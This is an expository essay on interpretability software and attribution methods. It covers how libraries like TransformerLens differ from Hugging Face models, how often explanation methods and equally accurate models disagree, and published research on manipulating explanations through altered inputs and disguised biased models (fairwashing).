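Researchers who study the inside of a language model face the same problem one step earlier, in the software they need to read and change its *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Most open models are available through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, but its code uses different names and structures for each model family. For example, the list of layers is named differently in GPT-2 and Llama.

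*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two ways that libraries handle models with different structures and component names. TransformerLens rewrites each model in its own code with a common structure, so researchers can reuse their experiments across models. NNsight wraps the original Hugging Face model and runs it unchanged, which preserves its behaviour but leaves researchers to deal with the inconsistent names.

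A rewritten model can differ from the original for several reasons, and some of the differences are deliberate. Language models repeatedly apply *layer normalisation* to a vector of activations $x$:

$$y = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is normally a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. TransformerLens' project notes explain that the rewritten model *folds* this step by default, moving $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the weights of the next layer. Suppose the fraction equals 1 for some entry, $\gamma$ is 2, $\beta$ is 0 and the next weight is 3. The original model calculates $1 \times 2 = 2$ and then $2 \times 3 = 6$. The folded model skips the first multiplication and uses a weight of 6, so it also gets 6. But the activation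 before the last multiplication is 2 in the original model and 1 in the folded model, and the gradient there is 3 in the original and 6 in the folded model.

The rewrite also centres some weights, which can remove the mean from a vector before normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, so the vectors $(1, 2, 6)$ and $(-2, -1, 3)$ produce the same result. But a researcher who measures the vector's length gets about 6.4 for the first and 3.7 for the second.

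Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be implementation invariant, but that requirement doesn't extend to activations inside a model. Poupart encountered this when reproducing introductory tasks from other libraries in TDHook, a new interpretability library, and checking that the results were consistent. Poupart lists reading activations as TransformerLens does as an exception, because TransformerLens changes the model in ways that prevented an exact reproduction.

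Such a default can cause an error when a user combines libraries. The tuned lens, a tool that converts activations from the middle of a model into word predictions, applies the model's final normalisation itself. The Tuned Lens tutorial therefore turns folding off when it loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens. A user who left folding on would give the tool a model whose last step already included part of the normalisation.

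Other differences are accidental. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* provides a version of GPT-2 that works without layer normalisation, and code for loading it into TransformerLens. The code has to set $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$ by hand because TransformerLens overwrites the value. With such a large $\epsilon$, the model divides by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or a million, whatever the variance is, so it no longer normalises anything. Without this step, TransformerLens would turn normalisation back on, and a researcher would be studying a different model from the one she had loaded. The code ends by printing the outputs of both versions so the user can check that they match.

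A rewritten model may also do the same arithmetic in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded. An answer in the forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment* gives this reason for small mismatches between Hugging Face models and vLLM, a library that reimplements them for speed. It adds that lower-precision numbers make the mismatches worse.

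Some models amplify these errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a word to the few subnetworks, or experts, that score highest for it. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses. For Mixtral, which is one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute error of the final scores, measured in half precision against the original model. A change of 0.002 in one word's score changes its odds against any other word by about 0.2%, which is too small to matter for most experiments. It matters more in studies of the experts themselves, because the two versions could use different experts for the same word.

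TransformerLens 3.0 now wraps the original model, as NNsight does, instead of rewriting it. The migration guide describes any divergence between the old rewrite and the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs". By default, the new version's activations match those from Hugging Face, and a compatibility mode restores the old numbers. The old rewrite still works but is due for removal in the next major version.

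Wrapping doesn't rule out errors, because someone still has to tell the wrapper how each model is organised. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* advises developers to compare the two versions layer by layer to find where they first differ. The most common cause it lists is wrong settings for rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating vectors through angles that depend on position.

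Not all other tools have moved to the new version. *CircuitKIT* (July 2026) describes a toolkit for finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Its developers had verified the toolkit against TransformerLens 2.18 and planned to support version 3. For now, a researcher using this toolkit and a colleague using the new default could get different activations from the same layer of the same model.

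### A change that raised no error

Wrapping the original model exposes researchers to changes in the original code. Dumas reports that in version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning their activations as a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a list whose first item was that tensor). He says this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

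The bugs could be silent because the same line of code is valid for both types. Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts together and wants to add a vector to the activations of all eight. Her code takes item zero of the layer's output. In the older version, item zero is the tensor of activations for all eight prompts. In the newer version, the output is already that tensor, so item zero is the activations for the first prompt. The program then adds the vector only to the first prompt's activations and reports no error. If the vector would have had the same effect on every prompt, the average effect she measures is one-eighth of the true one, and she may conclude that this layer hardly matters.

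Dumas's library, nnterp, is meant to catch such problems. It wraps NNsight, gives the parts of every model the same names, and always returns a layer's activations as a tensor whatever the original returns. It also runs four automatic checks whenever it loads a model:

1. The outputs of each part have the expected shape.
2. The attention probabilities, which determine how much each word draws on the others, add up to 1.
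3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas reports that these checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. But he calls them sanity checks and says they may miss subtle bugs, such as the library identifying the wrong part of a model. For example, a layer's attention part and the part after it usually output vectors of the same size, and changing either affects the model's output. If a configuration swapped their names, the first and third checks would probably still pass. None of the four checks compares an activation with a value known to be correct.

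Access to attention probabilities is especially fragile. nnterp finds them by referring to a variable inside the Hugging Face code, so access could break if a later release renames that variable. Getting them also requires a slower implementation of attention than the one many users run, because some fast implementations don't expose the probabilities.

Transformers is still changing quickly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0, dated 29 October 2026. NewReleases' *Release v5.6.0* describes an earlier change to how attention modules call their rotary position function, which will break code that uses the old route. This change is less dangerous than the one in 4.54, because a program that stops with an error can't produce a false finding.

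The number of published findings affected by such faults is unknown. Dumas doesn't name the experiments or estimate how wrong their results were. The Mixtral figure measures differences in a model's output and doesn't show whether any conclusion about the model would change. Researchers could find out by rerunning published experiments with the same weights and code on Transformers 4.53 and 4.54, or on the old and new TransformerLens, and counting how many conclusions change.

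## How often different methods and equally accurate models disagree

Software packages mostly return the same numbers when they run one method with the same settings, but analysts more often compare different methods. In a study posted in 2022 and published in revised form in 2024, Krishna and colleagues measured how much different methods disagree. The revised figures supersede the earlier ones. They include six kinds of model instead of eight, and 25 participants in the user study instead of 24.

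They used four datasets:

| Data | Model | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: criminal defendants, 7 features | Logistic regression, boosted trees, random forest, neural network | 1,198 |
| German Credit: borrowers, 20 features | The same four | 200 |
| AG News: news text | LSTM, a network that reads word by word | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC: photographs | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 1,449 |

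(COMPAS is a commercial program that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models learned to predict its risk score.)

The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which make 15 pairs. Only LIME and KernelSHAP work on tree models, because tree models have no gradients. For the methods that sample, Krishna and colleagues either raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used well above the recommended number, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

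### Disagreement on tables and text

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to put the features in opposite orders. This count may overstate the disagreement, because a pair could rank features similarly for a thousand defendants, reverse them for a few, and still be included. Two random rankings would have a negative correlation about half the time.

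The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed well with either method in the second. This pattern held across measures and models. It fits the argument that methods disagree because they measure different things, since the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contributions.

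Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when a rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other five measures is below 0.75. One cutoff for five measures is hard to interpret, because random rankings with random signs would score very differently on them:

| Measure | COMPAS, top 5 of 7 features | News text, top 11 of about 44 words |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 |
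| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 |

On COMPAS, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. Random rankings would produce the same pattern, so we can infer little about the methods from it.

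Rank agreement also fell as Krishna and colleagues compared more of the top features. Chance can't explain this, because the expected rank agreement between random rankings is one divided by the number of features, however many positions are compared. The methods must therefore agree more on the first few positions than on later ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a bank that has to name only the main reasons for a refusal.

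On news text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. That is low, but chance is about 0.02, and the measure is severe. Suppose one method ranks eleven words from first to eleventh, and another puts a new word first and moves the others down one place. They share ten of their top eleven words, yet their rank agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues also tried a gentler version, which gives partial credit for nearby positions:

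$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f}\left(1 - \frac{|R_A(f) - R_B(f)|}{k}\right).$$

The sum runs over the shared top features, and $R_A(f)$ and $R_B(f)$ are feature $f$'s positions in the two rankings. In the example, ten words each moved by one place, so the score is $\frac{10}{11}\left(1 - \frac{1}{11}\right) \approx 0.83$. On COMPAS, agreement was higher by this measure than by the strict one.

The methods still disagreed more on text than on tables, even on measures that chance affects less. KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other five methods was only 0.113, and LIME's was 0.273. The gradient and gradient times input methods agreed more with each other, sharing 61% of their top words, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

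On the two tabular datasets, the methods disagreed about as much on the neural network as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, so different methods go wrong in different ways. The methods may also all describe the complex model correctly but measure quantities that differ more when the model curves.

### Why regions agree and pixels don't

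The results for photographs were the most extreme. LIME and KernelSHAP scored *superpixels*, which are regions of an image, taken here from the object outlines supplied with the PASCAL photographs. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, and the methods shared 95% of their top regions. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

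One reason is that an image has far fewer regions than pixels. An image with five regions has only $2^5 = 32$ combinations of present and absent regions, so the 100 altered images that LIME and KernelSHAP each used could cover most of them. A text of 44 words has about 18 trillion combinations of present and absent words, and the two methods used 500 altered texts each. ResNet-18's usual input has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 positions to rank.

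Averaging also matters. Suppose two pixel maps contain the same weak signal, which is constant within each region, and each map adds its own random noise with 99 times the signal's variance. Across pixels, the ordinary correlation between the maps is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99} = 0.01.$$

If an analyst averages each map over regions of 1,000 pixels, the noise variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and the correlation becomes

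$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.099} \approx 0.91.$$

The two maps haven't changed. They disagree about which pixel matters most and agree about which object does.

This example shows that the unit alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the study, but the study can't show that it did, because Krishna and colleagues changed the methods along with the unit. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things. A fair comparison would total each of the two gradient-based maps within each region and correlate the totals.

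Another of their experiments suggests that the number of features isn't enough by itself to explain the disagreement. Overall disagreement didn't change drastically across tabular datasets with 7 to 128 features, but LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the dataset with 128 features.

The right unit for comparing explanations depends on the decision the reader has to make. A doctor who wants to know whether a model used the lung or a label in the corner of the X-ray needs explanations that agree on regions. A high correlation at the region level wouldn't justify a claim about the exact edge of a tumour.

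### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In interviews with 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often met some form of disagreement between them. All 25 already used such tools at work, so the figures don't describe data scientists in general.

Krishna and colleagues then ran a user study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and assumed that the defendant was correctly predicted to be high risk. For each pair, the participant said how much the two explanations agreed and, unless they agreed completely, which one to rely on.

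In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This doesn't show how often explanations disagree in practice, because the researchers chose which defendants to show. It's unclear how they chose them. According to the main text, they picked examples with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they picked the defendant who maximised the rank correlation for each pair, which would have selected the cases with the least disagreement.

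What participants did next is clearer. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". When they did pick a method, they tended to pick the same ones: they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has better theory or a newer paper, or is more stable | 33% |
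| The explanation matches intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the tools for tabular data | 23% |

Of the reasons participants gave, 56% concerned the method's reputation or customary use rather than the explanation on the screen. Some of these reasons may be good. One participant distrusted the gradient because it holds only very locally, which is true. But familiarity alone accounted for a quarter of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP, and someone who always picks the familiar tool gains nothing from running a second.

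Several participants intuitively preferred explanations that attributed the risk score to prior crimes and length of stay in jail, which seem like sensible grounds for it. If the network had learned to rely on race, this preference would lead them to reject the explanation that revealed it. One participant did notice that gradient times input attributed the score only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

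Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handle disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation; five had no clear way to resolve them; and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study's often-repeated figure of 86% who rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do is therefore 12 of 14 people.

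### When models give the same answer

All of these comparisons explain one model at a time. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) instead used Shapley values throughout and changed the model, to test whether models that make the same prediction also get the same explanation.

The study used 24 tabular datasets and five kinds of model. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Training each kind three times per dataset, with different random seeds, gave 360 models. Average accuracy was 82% to 83% for the tree models and 79% for logistic regression, so the models were only roughly equally accurate. Thackshanaramana kept the test records on which all five models predicted the same class (68.3% of test records on average) and compared the explanations for every pair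 of models.

Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.572, and 35.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Pairs of tree models averaged 0.676, while pairs of one tree model and one linear model averaged 0.415. This gap was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets.

The top-ranked features also differed. Thackshanaramana reports these results for 20 datasets:

| Result | Share of pairs |
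|---|---|
| At least one top-three feature differs, all pairs | 76.8% |
| At least one top-three feature differs, tree–linear pairs | 87.6% |
| No top-three feature in common, all pairs | 8.0% |

The 76.8% includes many small differences. If two models agree on the first two features and have a near tie for third place, a tiny change in one score is enough to count as a disagreement. Even so, 92% of pairs share at least one top-three feature. For a dataset with 20 features, two random rankings would do so only about 40% of the time.

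Differences between tree models and the linear model also explain only part of the 76.8%. Each record produces six tree–tree pairs and four tree–linear pairs. Since 87.6% of the tree–linear pairs differ, about 70% of the tree–tree pairs must differ too to give the overall figure. A bank that replaced XGBoost with LightGBM would therefore often change one of the three main reasons it gives, even for applicants whose result stayed the same.

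### Why both explanations can be right

Explanations of two models can differ and both be correct. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income and savings as high or low. Half of applicants have high income, half have high savings, and the two match for 95% of applicants. Model A approves anyone with high income, and model B approves anyone with high savings. They make the same decision for 95% of applicants and could be equally accurate. For an applicant who is high on both, the interventional Shapley values give income all the credit under model A and savings all the credit under model B. Both explanations are correct because the models use different features.

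Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only models whose outputs match on *every* input. Thackshanaramana selected models that agreed on a record's class but could disagree on other records. Those disagreements can change the Shapley values, which are calculated by comparing a model's output for the record with its outputs for altered versions of it. Two models that both class a defendant as high risk can also differ in confidence, with one giving, say, a 51% probability and the other 99%.

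The study's results on Adult, a dataset used to predict income from census records, seem to show a real difference of this kind. Among 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same class, at least one top-three feature differed for 99.5%. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. The "relationship" feature has values such as husband and wife, so XGBoost could infer much of the information in "sex" without using that column. An auditor who looked only for "sex" in the top three would flag one model and pass the other, although both might treat men and women differently. A direct check would be to change each feature in turn and measure how much each model's output changes.

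Linear models also can't express some patterns that trees can. If features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $j$ in a linear model with weight $w_j$ is

$$w_j\bigl(x_j - \text{average of } x_j\bigr),$$

which doesn't depend on any other feature. In a tree model that has learned that experience pays more for educated workers, the credit for experience does depend on education. Thackshanaramana argues that such interactions drive the gap between the two classes of model.

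The paper also includes a stronger claim, a theorem that when the true relationship contains an interaction, the gap can't disappear however much data the models are trained on. The proof has a flaw. It concludes that two tree models end up with the same explanation because their predictions become the same. But that reasoning would also apply to a tree model and a linear model whose predictions become the same, so their explanations would converge too. That leaves only the experiments to support the claim.

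### How much of the gap comes from the type of model

Thackshanaramana regards a smaller, controlled experiment as the central result. On identical splits of 20 datasets, the rank correlation was exactly 1.000 between two XGBoost models trained with different seeds, but averaged 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement.

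The perfect score is suspicious, though, because XGBoost by default uses every record and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. In that case, the experiment compares a model with itself. This shows that the tool gives repeatable results, but retraining on resampled data would be a better control.

A further comparison included neural networks:

| Pair | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
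|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations for two neural networks agreed hardly more than those for a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the random starting point and order of training, and accepts that it complicates the claim that the class of model determines the explanation. Retraining a neural network with the same design may change its explanations almost as much as switching to another design.

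Part of the main gap may also come from using different tools, TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. The two can fill in absent features differently, which matters when features are correlated. A check that used LIME for both classes found correlations of 0.658 for tree–tree pairs and 0.580 for tree–linear pairs, a gap of 0.078, compared with 0.261 with Shapley values. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a straight line to every model, which hides some of the differences. This is plausible, but the check covered only five datasets and can't separate that effect from the effect of using the same tool for both classes.

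The paper proposes scoring each record's reliability as the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that agree on the prediction. When the score from four models was above 0.7, the fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The score measures how widely an explanation is shared among models, so a low score doesn't mean that the explanation is wrong for the model the bank uses. The score also depends on which models are compared. With four tree models and one linear model, perfect agreement among the trees and a correlation of 0.3 with the linear model give $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.3)/10 = 0.72$, which counts as reliable.

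*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) reports a related result for six classifiers that can give one item several labels. They largely agreed on the labels but relied on different sets of features when no single feature dominated. White's explanation tool, FLEX, uses only the input data and the labels a classifier assigns, so two classifiers that assigned identical labels would get identical explanations. If the finding rests on FLEX's output, the differences in features must come from items the classifiers labeled differently. That makes the finding weaker evidence that classifiers reach the same answer for different reasons.

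### Comparing libraries, methods and models

The available results don't use a common scale, but they give a rough idea of the three effects.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Network, method and settings | Mostly equal to within a millionth |
| Method, news text | Model | KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the others: 0.113 |
| Method, image regions | Model | LIME and KernelSHAP: 0.90 |
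| Method, pixels | Model | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad: 0.001 |
| Model, tree and tree | Predicted class, TreeSHAP | 0.676 |
| Model, tree and linear | Predicted class | 0.415 |

Switching libraries clearly has a smaller effect than switching methods or models when the settings match. With default settings the effect could be much larger, because explanations computed with different baselines measure different things. The effects of switching methods and switching models can't be ranked. Correlations between methods range from almost zero to 0.90, depending on the pair and the unit, and the results for models fall inside that range. The results for models also come from tabular data, where methods agree more than they do on text.

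The effect of the explanation method may have no single size, because it depends on the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, treat the amount of disagreement between methods as something a developer can set during training. The effect of the model also depends on the method, since the gap between tree and linear models was over three times as large with Shapley values as with LIME.

A study of all three effects would need to explain the same inputs with every combination of model, method and library. For one feature of one input, an analyst could then split each score into parts:

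$$a_{mel} = \mu + M_m + E_e + L_l + (ME)_{me} + \dots + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score. The terms $M_m$, $E_e$ and $L_l$ are the shifts due to the model, explanation method and library, and $(ME)_{me}$ is the extra shift when a particular method is used with a particular model. The dots stand for the other combinations. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation between repeated runs with different seeds. Scores from different methods have different units, so the analyst would first have to convert them to ranks or another common scale.

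The models would need to match on their predicted probabilities across the comparison data, not just on the predicted class of the input being explained. Researchers would also need to retrain each type of model several times on resampled data, to separate the effect of model type from chance variation in training. They would have to run the libraries once with matched settings and once with defaults, since the two runs measure different things. Gradient-based methods can't explain ordinary tree models, so a study that applies every method to every model, including trees, would have to rely on perturbation-based methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

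COMPAS would be a practical dataset to start with. Krishna and colleagues and Thackshanaramana both used it, with seven features, to train logistic regression, boosted trees and a random forest. Each defendant would need 300 explanations to cover those three types of model, five retrained copies of each, two methods, two libraries and five seeds. Adding a few models with hand-set weights, for which the correct Shapley values are known, would also let the researchers see which of the disagreeing scores were wrong.

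## Whether agreement survives deliberate manipulation

The disagreements that Krishna et al. and Thackshanaramana measured were not deliberate, but some people have reasons to want a false explanation. A lender may want to hide that its model relies on race, and someone who tampers with a scan may want the doctor to look at the wrong part of it. If these people can make several tools agree on a false explanation, an analyst who has reason to suspect manipulation can't rely much on agreement.

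Some adversarial tests alter the input slightly, so that the explanation changes but the output stays almost the same. Others alter the model so that its explanations hide what it relies on, while its decisions stay almost the same. An outsider might alter an input, but the person who alters a model is usually its owner, who has to satisfy an auditor.

### Altered inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the heatmaps from the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients shifted to other parts of the picture. In a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus of all three heatmaps to a cloud above the truck.

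Random changes of the same size also had a large effect. On average, the maps before and after shared less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, though this is well above the 2% expected for two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a picture of about 50,000. The random changes left the maps highlighting mostly the same regions, while the deliberate changes moved the regions as well.

Explanations based on training examples instead of features have the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues tested influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. After a deliberate change to the picture, an average of only two of the five most influential training examples stayed in the top five.

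Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the false explanation in advance. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until its heatmap looked like that of a cat. They did this for 100 random images with each of six methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The network's classification never changed, and its outputs typically changed by around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

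### Why the output stays put while the gradient turns

A function can have small ripples that barely affect its value but have a large effect on its slope. For example, take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.02 \sin(100\,x_2),$$

with the angle in radians. The ripple never adds or subtracts more than 0.02, but the gradient is $(1,\ 2\cos(100\,x_2))$, so the score for $x_2$ swings between 2 and −2.

| $x_2$ | Output at $x_1 = 1$ | Gradient |
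|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | (1, 2) |
| 0.0157 | 1.02 | (1, 0) |
| 0.0314 | 1.00 | (1, −2) |

At the first point, $x_2$ is the most important feature and raises the output. A move of 0.0157 makes it irrelevant, and another move of the same size makes it the most important feature again, but now it lowers the output.

Dombrowski and colleagues make this precise. The gradient is always at right angles to the surface on which the output is constant, so it can turn quickly only where that surface bends sharply. If $n(p)$ is the gradient at $p$ scaled to length 1, then for two nearby points on the surface,

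$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area and $d$ is the distance between the points along the surface. ReLU units give the surface kinks, where the curvature is infinite. (The theorem itself covers networks with a smooth version of the ReLU.)

Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients the hardest of their three methods to manipulate, and the example suggests why. With baseline $(0, 0)$, its contributions at the three points are $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.02)$ and $(1, 0)$. They barely change because the method adds up the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input, and the ripples cancel. In a real network, features interact, so this protection is only partial. Completeness fixes only the sum of the contributions, so credit can still move from one pixel to another while the output stays the same.

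The number of inputs also matters. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, smaller pictures were harder to manipulate, which supports their claim that fragility grows with dimension. They also argue for the claim using a one-unit model like this one. If a unit has $n$ inputs with equal weights of $1/\sqrt{n}$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight moves the unit by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. That is $2\epsilon$ for a loan application with four features and about $388\epsilon$ for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. But in this model all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so their ranking can change only in a network with several units.

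Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the tools are broken. The gradient correctly describes the network at both the original picture and the altered one, just as all three gradients in the table are correct. Two pictures that look the same to a person can have different explanations.

### Models that hide what they use

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) started with three biased models, two that predicted from race alone and one that predicted from gender alone. They then disguised each model so that it still used only race or gender on realistic records but relied on a harmless decoy feature when a record looked like one of the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German borrowers.

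The table gives the share of held-out records on which the sensitive feature lost first place in the explanation.

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. In a similar example, SHAP's score for race shrank but didn't reach zero. Slack and colleagues say in their introduction that neither tool flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test record. That claim is too strong, because SHAP still ranked race first for 16% of defendants even with one decoy.

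Disguising the models to fool SHAP also changed some of their decisions. The models built to fool LIME made the same decision as the openly biased model on every held-out record, but those built to fool SHAP did so on 91% of records for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and only 75% for the communities data. Wherever the decisions differed, the disguised model had used the decoy on a real record. The 100% result for SHAP on the communities data therefore came from a model that had partly stopped discriminating.

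These figures suggest one reason SHAP was harder to mislead. LIME, as Slack and colleagues simulated it, adds noise to every feature, so the resulting records are easy to recognise as artificial. SHAP keeps some of a record's real values and replaces the rest with values typical of the data, so its artificial records look more like real ones. A second reason, given by Slack and colleagues, is that SHAP's scores have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. With two decoys, this spreads the credit over several features, which can leave race in first place.

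### Records that can't exist

The underlying problem is that these tools test the model on records that never occur. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1 and are always equal in the bank's data. Every real applicant is then $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. A tool that changes the features independently also tries $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, so half of the possible test points match no real applicant.

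The model could also take an unrelated feature $x_3$, and output $x_1$ when $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3$ otherwise. For every real applicant the output would be $x_1$, and $x_3$ would have no effect. But for an applicant with $(1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0, 0)$, the output is 1 whenever at least two of the three features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature, including $x_3$, gets a Shapley value of 1/3.

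The problem gets worse with more matching features. If five features are always equal, 30 of their 32 combinations are impossible. If the model outputs their shared value when all five match and the decoy's value otherwise, the decoy gets 2/3 of the credit and each of the five gets 1/15.

Gradients have the same problem. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry that a function defined only on the surface where the real data lie can be extended to the surrounding space with any slopes at right angles to the surface. In the example with two equal features, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ give the same output for every real applicant, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$. An owner who wants $x_1$ to look unimportant can pick the model $x_2$ without changing any decisions.

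Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that owners can also manipulate the explanations of large image networks. They retrained three networks so that the heatmaps highlighted the edges of every picture, avoided the pixels that had mattered most, or moved away from their original centre. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Unlike an altered picture, an altered network gives misleading explanations of pictures that its owner has never seen. Heo, Joo and Moon also retrained a network that predicts income from census data so that LRP no longer showed its reliance on race and sex.

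Grad-CAM was among the tools misled, although it had passed the model-randomisation test. That test checks whether a tool's explanations depend on the model, and it wasn't designed to detect models manipulated to produce misleading explanations.

### Whether misleading one tool misleads the others

Heo and colleagues altered each network to mislead one tool, then measured the effect on Grad-CAM, LRP and the gradient. The table shows the share of 10,000 pictures for which each tool counted as misled, meaning that its heatmap moved close enough to the edges to meet a cutoff Heo and colleagues chose.

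| Network | Aimed at | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 1% | 88% | 67% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89% | 6% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42% | 83% | 81% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97% | 1% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 36% | 27% | 88% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0% | 92% |

Across all three manipulations, 17 of the 18 altered networks misled the targeted tool on more than half of the pictures. The 18 networks misled the other two tools that often in only 10 of 36 cases, and two networks misled all three tools that often. Manipulation usually didn't transfer to the other tools, although Heo and colleagues emphasise that it does transfer. An analyst who ran all three tools would have seen them disagree about most of these networks.

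Another experiment by Heo and colleagues, however, produced a worrying exception. They used pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire truck, and tried to swap the explanations for the two. A VGG19 network manipulated to fool LRP misled LRP on about 95% of 200 pictures and Grad-CAM on 96.5%. Both tools tended to highlight the fire truck as the reason for the answer "elephant". An analyst who checked LRP against Grad-CAM would have found them agreeing on a false explanation, even though the manipulation targeted only LRP.

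All three of these tools use gradients in some way, and Heo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the transfer. Among perturbation-based tools, Slack and colleagues report that models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP fooled LIME to varying degrees. Although LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, a difference in how they sample was enough to reveal the manipulation.

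Direct tests of one manipulation against both gradient-based and perturbation-based tools are hard to find. Slack and colleagues left gradient-based tools to future work. However, SmoothGrad and C-LIME are provably equivalent when they use the same noise, so anything that misleads one misleads the other equally.

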